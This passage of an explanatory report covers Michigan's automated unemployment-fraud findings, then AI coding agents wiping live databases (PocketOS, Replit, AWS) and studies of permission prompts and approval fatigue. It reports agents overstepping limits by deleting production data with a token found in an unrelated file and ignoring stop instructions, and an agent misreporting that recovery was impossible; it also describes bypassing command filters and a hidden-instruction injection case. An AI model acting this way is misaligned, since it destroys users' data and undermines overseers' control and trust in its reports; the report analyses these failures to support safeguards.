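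An older version of the questionnaire had warned that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. The agency left this warning out of the new version, although CSG had advised it to make the form clearer. People who telephoned for an explanation of a finding rarely got through. State auditors found that the agency failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the number on its notices.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff named in the lawsuit, drew benefits from January to June 2013 and chose to receive notices online. Her former employer then objected that she had left her job voluntarily. In May 2014 an agency examiner opened a fraud case, which caused MiDAS to post a questionnaire to her account and email her. Because she did not respond, the agency found in May 2015 that she had committed fraud.

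The district court reports that the agency charged Cahoo $34,475, consisting of a $28,380 penalty and $7,095 in benefits to be repaid. Those parts add up to $35,475, the total in a restitution letter quoted in the appeal, so the court's figure is probably an error. Cahoo learned the amount from her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy. She admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency and left letters in her account unread because she was no longer claiming benefits. That weakens her complaint that the agency gave her no notice, but it is not evidence that she lied about why she left her job.

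Agency spokesman Ken Silfven told WDET, in *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, that nothing was wrong with the system and that employers had supplied inaccurate information. He also said that federal timeliness rules meant the agency could not wait forever for a reply. The agency did need some way to close cases when nobody answered, but it could have decided them on the evidence it had, and recorded an overpayment without a finding of fraud where it had no evidence of intent. Lack of time was hardly the obstacle in Cahoo's case, since more than a year passed between the questionnaire and the finding. Michigan's staff had months to intervene, far longer than the minutes Knight's staff had.

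The agency switched off the automated fraud findings in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, gave the order after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a court ruling reported by WGVU News (2021). The dissenting judge noted that the Department of Labor had also just learned of the automation and had warned that it was unlawful, although the agency denied that this was why it stopped them. That November, the department reported six violations of federal law in the agency's practices.

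Collection on old findings continued after new automated findings stopped. Hyon Pak, another plaintiff, lost a federal tax refund in 2016 because of findings MiDAS had made in December 2014, which the agency later reversed. Repaying the money cannot fully repair such harm, because people had already lost homes, gone bankrupt or had their credit records damaged.

### What the state's reviews found

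In 2016 the agency rechecked 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made automatically. It reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). FOX 17 (2016) reported that the agency had done the review itself, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% figure applied to automated decisions. But later accounts often credit the review to the state's Auditor General or present 93% as the error rate for the whole system.

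In August 2017, the agency finished a larger review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Findings reviewed | Number of cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by computer, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
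| Made by computer, results of August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer and referred to an investigator, results of August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The 2016 cases are probably among the 40,195 computer-made findings, though the August announcement does not give the overlap. If all of them are, the agency reversed about 13,200 (74%) of the other 17,768, which lowers the combined reversal rate to 85%.

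The agency's categories also seem to have shifted. In January 2017, in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, it described the roughly 30,000 remaining cases as ones that had later involved staff. By August it was counting far more cases as decided by computer than it had reviewed in 2016. Growth in the total number of cases explains only about half of that increase, so some cases the agency first described as involving staff must later have been counted as decided by computer.

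The error rate was 85% in cases decided by computer and 44% in cases with an investigator, but this difference does not show that investigators reduced errors, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. For example, a claimant who ticked "Other" left the automatic process, while one who did not respond could remain in it. The computer group may therefore have contained more people about whom the agency knew almost nothing, and investigators may have received more cases with real evidence of fraud. Either difference would produce a gap even if the investigators prevented no errors.

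The Talent Investment Agency reported that, in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. They could still owe the overpayment, but not the penalty. For a debt like Cahoo's, that would mean owing $7,095 instead of $35,475.

The agency also reversed some findings because evidence was missing. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's May 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, covers the cases with staff involvement. In some of these, the agency had accused people of fraud based on averaged wages, without weekly figures. It reversed those findings unless the employer supplied the weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. A few people who had cheated may have escaped a penalty as a result.

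### Why adding people did not suffice

Even if investigators prevented many errors, the agency reversed 44% of the findings in their group. Averaged wages help explain why. According to the progress report, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that involved staff by May 2017, and 72% of those had relied on averaged wages. An investigator who opened such a file would see earnings in a week when the person had claimed benefits, even if the person had earned the money two months later. The investigator had to ask for weekly records to find the mistake.

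Staff could also make findings by applying the same logic trees as the software. If the rule was to find fraud when a person did not reply, an employee who followed it reached the same result as MiDAS. The contractors argued in court that agency examiners, not the computer, had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The judge replied that this missed the point because the rules determined the outcome either way.

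Employees' names appear beside almost every step in the record of Michelle Davison's case. In October 2014 the agency sent a questionnaire to an address she said she had left, and in November the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. Davison telephoned in December and gave a new address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it issued a fraud finding and charged her $6,962. She won a late appeal in 2017. Any of the several employees who handled the file could have connected the returned notice with the unanswered questionnaire.

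CSG had advised the agency to have the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it. If the examiner disagreed, the case would go to a manager for approval. The agency instead let MiDAS issue findings directly.

Requiring a person's approval before the system acted would have given someone a chance to notice a returned letter. But CSG's version made it easier to agree with the software than to disagree, since examiners had to involve a manager only when they disagreed. CSG also wanted the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. Under that pressure, and with averaged wages on the screen, examiners might have approved most of what the software recommended. To do better, they would have needed weekly wages, time to contact the claimant and permission to depart from the logic trees.

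The dissenting judge wrote that Stephen Geskey, who headed the agency's policy group, repeatedly advised against using the trees to find fraud, and that Moffett-Massey refused to abolish them. Complaints continued after the agency switched to human decisions in August 2015. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress from the Detroit area, said in May 2016 that the agency was still breaking federal rules on notice and fair procedure. According to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, the plaintiffs alleged that staff after the switch used no more discretion than MiDAS had.

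Appeals also provided human review, but it came late and only for people who knew they needed it. According to the dissent, claimants who got a hearing often did not know what evidence they had to answer, because they could not see the records in MiDAS and the agency had no paper copies.

### The lawsuits

The US Constitution forbids a state to take a person's property without due process, which usually means first telling the person about the accusation and giving them a fair chance to respond. An early federal lawsuit relied on this principle and led to a 2017 settlement, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and hold off collecting money while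 an appeal was pending.

Cahoo and the other plaintiffs sought damages from officials and contractors. In 2019 a federal appeals court let their due process claim proceed. It reasoned that any reasonable official would have known that taking benefits in the way the plaintiffs alleged was unlawful. By the time the case returned to the appeals court in 2023, the district court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, and only four plaintiffs remained.

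In the 2023 decision, two of the three judges granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The agency had not cut off ongoing benefits for any of the four plaintiffs. It had sent each of them notices with a right to appeal, and took money or refused new benefits only months or years later. The majority found no earlier case that would have made clear to the officials that this procedure was unlawful. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

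The dissenting judge argued that the harm occurred when the agency issued the fraud finding, because the finding imposed the debt and the penalty. The judge therefore thought that a later appeal came too late, and that a jury should have decided whether the two officials were responsible. The disagreement matters for any automated process with an appeal at the end, because if the harm begins only when money leaves someone's account, an organisation can let software make accusations and rely on the accused to contest them.

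The majority still criticised MiDAS, writing that it did not make sense to let a computer program make findings about a person's intent. It also objected to the averaging of wages and the size of the penalties. It said it would have reached the same legal result if employees had run the process at every step.

The decision did not resolve the claims against FAST and CSG. The four plaintiffs later settled with the two companies for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies said they would have won at trial.

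A separate case in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, led to a larger settlement of $20 million. The state agreed to pay it in 2022, after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that year that the plaintiffs could receive damages from the state. Michigan Public (2022) noted that not everyone wrongly accused would qualify. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, and Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people would share the money.

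In the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the unemployment agency's director said that the lawsuit had shown the limitations of its computer system and that a replacement was on the way. Newer software alone would not have stopped the agency from averaging wages or penalizing people who did not respond, because both practices came from its own rules.

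### The ban on computer-only findings

Michigan also changed its law. A state representative introduced a bill in October 2015 (MichiganVotes, *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*, 2016), and the new rule took effect in April 2017. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* now forbids the agency from finding fraud "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional.

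The second requirement is stricter than the first. European rules on automated decisions also apply to decisions made "solely" by automated means, and an organisation can try to avoid such a rule by adding a person who approves whatever the computer produces. Michigan's wording requires that person to look at the facts and reach a separate conclusion, though an outsider may struggle to tell whether they did, especially if the only record is a name beside a completed step.

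Other changes address the causes of the errors more directly. For benefit years since May 2017, the agency must have weekly wage information from the employer before it can find fraud based on unreported earnings. The usual penalty for a first offence now equals the overpayment, down from up to four times that amount. Since July 2026, under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Michigan Employment Security Act*, the agency must check other official records for a person's address when it finds fraud and send the finding to the most recent address. These rules would have helped even where an employee only followed the procedure.

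### AI and food assistance in 2026

The ban covers unemployment insurance, but other Michigan agencies also decide who receives public money. In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health department, told state senators that the department had begun using an AI tool to read food assistance cases. Staff can check only a small number of cases by hand, but Knezek said the tool would let the department scan every case before the state pays and direct staff to those most likely to contain an error. Michigan Advance reported the testimony and the reactions to it in *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

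The department faces financial pressure of its own. A new federal law requires states to pay part of the cost of food assistance according to how often they make payment errors. Wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error, so under this rule a state can lose money by paying someone too much but not by turning away someone who qualifies. This gives the state a reason to prefer a tool that readily flags people.

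Michele Gilman, a University of Baltimore law professor who represents people receiving benefits, asked how well the department had tested the tool. Gilman also warned that false alarms are common because fraud is rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 cases are fraudulent, a tool that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest cases would flag 900 fraudulent cases and 1,980 honest ones. If staff trusted those flags, more than two-thirds of their accusations would be wrong. Gilman argued that reviewers need to understand the tool's limits and that officials, not the supplier, must answer for its mistakes.

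The department replied that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision and that the tools only flag discrepancies. Its spokeswoman said it uses approved tools inside its secure system, and later named Google's Vertex AI as the platform behind the case reader. Applicants are told that the department may check their information against other data. In the replies that Michigan Advance published, the department did not say how it had tested the tool, how much time staff would get to examine a flagged case, or what would happen if an applicant did not answer a question about it.

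## The PocketOS deletion: an AI agent with access to live systems

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to destroy the backups as well. The agent chose to delete the database while trying to fix a different problem. Nobody had written a rule or given an instruction that called for the deletion, whereas Knight's and Michigan's software had followed rules that people wrote.

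The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. Railway, which hosted the database, replied on 29 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on what the agent did but differ on what access it had and what happened to the backups.

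### Nine seconds

PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system where developers test changes before customers see them. The live system is called the production environment. During the task, the agent found that a credential, a password or key that lets one program log in to another, did not match. A person had started the task, but this mismatch led to the deletion.

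The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to control its services. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live data.

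When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this answer a confession and relies on it heavily, and Futurism cited that reliance as a reason for caution. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, and the reason it gives may be plausible but wrong. The evidence for the command and the token is stronger, because Railway confirmed both.

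On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What Railway recovered

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the recovery appeared complete, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back.

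Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). But Crane had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. The wait took up most of the weekend. Railway restored the bookings too late for Saturday's customers, so the deletion was not fully reversible.

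Crane believed the backups were gone, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted them. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, and the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. Either way, Crane did not know a usable copy existed.

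The accounts also leave different impressions of how surprising the deletion was. Crane quotes Cooper's first reaction as "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." But 11 days earlier, a customer had reported on Railway's support forum that they had used the API's delete command on the wrong volume and lost production data (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the command was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

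### Controls that would have stopped the deletion

The following safeguards were missing when the agent made its mistake. Any one of them would have prevented the loss or made it easy to undo.

| What happened | Control that would have helped | Who could have provided it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file | Keeping such tokens where the agent cannot read them | PocketOS |
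| A token created for web domains could delete storage | A token limited to one task | Railway, by offering it, and PocketOS, by choosing it |
| Work in staging reached live data | Test credentials that do not work on live systems | PocketOS and Railway |
| One command was enough | Confirmation by a person, required by Railway's software | Railway |
| The deletion took effect at once | A delay during which the customer can undo it | Railway |
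| The backups seemed to disappear with the data | Backups stored apart, which the customer can find | Railway and PocketOS |

Crane wrote that customers could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project or environment, but admitted that it had not made the choice obvious. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the live volume. But PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its live services, and Abdelwahab does not mention a token that permits only domain changes. The closest option has finer permissions but is meant for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

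Railway also let customers separate staging from production, but an account-wide token worked in both. Separation depends on both how a company arranges its systems and who holds which credentials. If the agent could have found only staging credentials, Railway's software would have rejected its request, regardless of what the agent assumed about the volume.

Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the action by text message or email. Typing the name would not be enough, because an agent can do that too. A message to a person's phone is safer if the agent cannot read it and the person checks the action before approving it. However, waiting for that approval would interrupt ordinary scripts that delete volumes, and Railway built its API for such scripts.

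A delay avoids that problem, since the script can carry on while the data remains recoverable. Railway already held volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but not those deleted through its API. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too. Crane noticed the loss within minutes and could have undone it if the delay had been in place.

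The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before it runs out. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen. The delay also protects only whole volumes. The forum user docrocket-mad started a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command erased data inside a database. The volume still existed, so there was no deleted volume to restore. One reply explained that this situation lacked the safeguards of the PocketOS case.

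Separate backups protect against more kinds of mistake. Railway's documentation describes an option, which customers have to switch on, that continuously archives a database's changes in a separate storage area so that they can restore the database to any moment in the archive. When customers restore an ordinary volume backup, Railway keeps the previous volume and waits for them to review the change, so a mistaken restoration is less dangerous.

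### Why instructions are weaker than limits

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, contained others. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and wanted the host's software to enforce the limits.

The wording of the rules was part of the problem. In its answer to Crane, the agent quoted a ban on destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool programmers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Whoever wrote the rule would surely have objected to the deletion, but the agent had to extend the rule to a case it did not mention. Like preset shutdown conditions, such a rule depends on someone foreseeing the danger.

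A broader rule against touching live data might still have failed because the agent misunderstood the situation. If it had classified the volume as part of staging, it could have deleted the volume without applying the rule. A limit in Railway's software would not have depended on the agent's classification, because the software could have checked what the token permitted and refused the command.

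Agents also sometimes ignore clear instructions. Crane describes a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. If a rule applies 10,000 times a year and a company's agents follow it 99.9% of the time, they will still break it about ten times.

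Limits work only if they cover every route to an action, as brokers' order limits can. Railway's did not, so the agent was able to bypass the dashboard's protections by using the API. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, a connection that gives them a fixed set of tools and short-lived access, and says that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, or find a token elsewhere and bypass the server.

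Instructions remain useful within the limits set by access controls. An agent allowed to edit bookings can enter the wrong date, and no access setting can block that error without also blocking correct changes.

### Replit, July 2025

Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent made by Replit, an online service for building software, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app by describing to the agent what it should do. SaaStr reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent ran destructive commands in response to empty results from the database.

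SaaStr had told the agent to stop changing the code and had repeated the instruction 11 times in capital letters, but the agent carried on. SaaStr had also assumed that the test and live versions of the app used different databases, but they shared one. Any mistake during testing could therefore damage live data, even if the agent knew which database it was using.

The agent then falsely said that recovery was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also notes that it had no access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so it may not have known. Either way, an agent that has just caused damage is not a reliable source on how to repair it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost.

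Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X on 20 July 2025 and wrote that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post reproduced by NDTV (2025). Masad promised a refund and an investigation, and said Replit had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Replit also announced a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted it would enforce a true freeze on changes.

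Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, describes a stronger limit. The agent can read the live database through a copy but cannot change it. It can change the structure of the test database, and Replit applies those changes to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags any changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them. If a user deletes a live database, Replit's support staff can recover it for up to seven days afterward.

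Older apps took longer to protect. Under Replit's previous system, copies of an app could share one database with the original, and Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, nearly 11 months after Masad's announcement. The new limit covers only databases that Replit manages, but some apps connect to an outside database using credentials the owner has stored in the project. If the agent can use those credentials, it may be able to change live data, much as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found.

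### The AWS interruption, December 2025

Amazon has a different explanation for an outage at its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system in mid-December, and that customers then could not use it for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the company gave AI tools the same permissions as their users. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

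Amazon published a reply the next day. It confirmed a brief interruption to Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. In the reply, Amazon did not say how long the interruption lasted or what Kiro did. But it had acknowledged that AI was involved when it told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

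Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then said in its reply that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the event affected only an internal system or another part of Amazon.

Amazon is right that permissions matter whether a person or an AI agent uses them. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Narrower permissions would have stopped both the agent and a careless engineer. The danger is not unique to AI, as the case of the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume shows.

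Still, how often something goes wrong depends on what an agent or engineer chooses to do, as well as on what their permissions allow. Few engineers would delete a live environment to fix a small fault. The same misconfiguration is more dangerous with an agent that is more willing to take drastic steps. "User error" and "AI error" can therefore both describe the December incident.

Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder argued that this fits poorly with Amazon's claim that the cause was simply user error. The two are compatible, since peer review can catch users' errors, but the change suggests that Amazon had relied too much on each engineer's settings being correct.

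The role of AI at Amazon came up again in March. Fortune (2026) cited reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI had not caused it.

### The dispute over responsibility

Crane mainly blames Railway and Cursor for the deletion, and considers Railway arguably worse because its weaknesses affected every customer with live data on its platform. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" was responsible and that the customer had given it a token with full permissions. That description implies that PocketOS and its agent were at fault, but Cooper also acknowledged that the API lacked the delay Railway used elsewhere.

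Some of Railway's other customers thought that PocketOS had been careless. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread opened by sungkhum, one wrote that people would be fine if they did not leave such a key "in a random file". Others in the thread wanted tokens with narrower permissions. Crane says that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do, and that Railway gave no warning when the token was created. This is a reasonable defence of storing the token, but a weaker defence of relying on one company for both the data and its recent backups, especially when Railway warned in its documentation that they could disappear together.

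Cursor's responsibility is harder to judge. Crane points out that the company advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments, and these did not stop the deletion. But Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands. If PocketOS had turned approval prompts off, it had given the agent more authority than the routine task suggests. If the prompts were on and someone approved the command, a failure of human review contributed to the deletion.

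Anthropic supplied the model that chose to delete the volume. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor when it reported the recovery. Stopping to ask about the mismatch would have prevented the loss. A developer can train models to do this more often, but guaranteeing that a model will always stop is much harder.

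Railway had the most effective means of preventing the loss, although it was neither the agent's provider nor its deployer. Within five days it changed the API so that customers could undo deletions, whether a person, a script or an agent had sent the command. PocketOS could have protected itself by keeping better backups and storing its token more carefully, but it could not have added a delay to Railway's API.

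Newer models have not removed the need for such controls. In July 2026, Alexander Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a database after mistaking a live environment for a test one. This time, the backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and had reportedly wiped a finished television season.

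## Whether people catch bad actions when asked to approve them

Requiring approval before an action protects a system only if the person approving it can tell bad requests from good ones. Much of the evidence on this comes from AI coding tools, because they request approval so often. They do this through permission prompts, which describe the agent's next action and let the user allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that these prompts present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

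In the experiments below, people refused between 14% and 76% of the bad requests they saw. They did best when bad requests were common and explained on screen, and worst when one bad request appeared among many routine ones.

### How a coding tool handles a request

To edit a file or run a command, a coding agent must send a request to the program around it, which can carry out the action, block it or ask the user first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default rules of six tools. When an agent tried to change a file in the user's project, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor allowed it, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked the user. For a file outside the project, Cursor allowed the change, Claude Code and OpenCode asked, and the other three blocked it.

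Shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, are harder to sort because they can do almost anything. Most of the tools compare the text of a command with a list of patterns, and Claude Code had about 150 such rules. But the text doesn't reliably show what a command will do. For example, if a rule blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, an agent can still delete the file with a line of Python.

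Claude Code's auto mode adds a model that decides in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sequence:

1. The tool allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later with version control.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
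4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who keep that setting see far fewer approval prompts.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means people check requests less carefully as the requests pile up, and may stop checking altogether. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had a flaw that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 come from the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers attribute 80 reports partly to automatic approval, where the user had let the agent act without prompts, and 31 to approval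 prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

These counts cannot measure how often approval fails, because people rarely file a report when a prompt prevents damage. In 83 of the reports, someone described a weakness without demonstrating any harm. An AI agent did much of the labelling, although the researchers reviewed its work. The 80 cases also don't show that prompts would have helped, since the users might have approved the harmful actions anyway.

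Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, while an earlier post of its gave 93%. Careful reviewers would also approve most requests, because most are harmless. If one request in 500 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

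In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline fits approval fatigue, but about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure. Some testers may have already had a habit of clicking "yes", or may not have understood the command.

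The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no project of their own to lose, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was considering replacing manual approval at the time. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still approve more than half.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The Citigroup trader who faced 711 alerts had a similar way to get past them.

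### How developers describe their own decisions

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, nearly half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default.

About 77% of respondents check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees mentioned repetition, the number of requests and deadlines. One said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would not read anything.

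Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other permissions. Read-only access can still cause harm, because an agent that reads a password can leak it. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues could classify by type. Many respondents recognise this danger, since 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

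After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

The study relies on how volunteers described their own behavior. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents. Nearly half of the respondents said they read prompts carefully, while only 14% of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. The two groups are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that people may overestimate how well they check.

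As people gain experience, they rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting the agent. The Decoder reported Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, this share exceeds 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, and the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%.

Trust may not explain the whole change. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to choose the settings they preferred. Anthropic makes this point in a text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

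The PocketOS deletion was too quick for anyone to interrupt. Relying on watching an agent and interrupting it may also lead developers to review its approval requests less closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes this as a hypothesis for future research.

### What the prompt shows

An approval prompt usually shows only the next action, which may look harmless without its history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can see the problem only by knowing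 where the contents came from.

The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
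| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two screens contained identical facts, so comparing them tests only how the facts were arranged. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points. But the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Reviewers took about twice as long with the consequence screen as with the short description.

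The consequence screen did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on several linked steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Half of the requests in this study were bad, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work. The statements of consequence were also always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them missed seven of 120 violations and could not reach a verdict on six more. A reviewer who trusts an incomplete statement could approve a harmful action with more confidence than they would without it.

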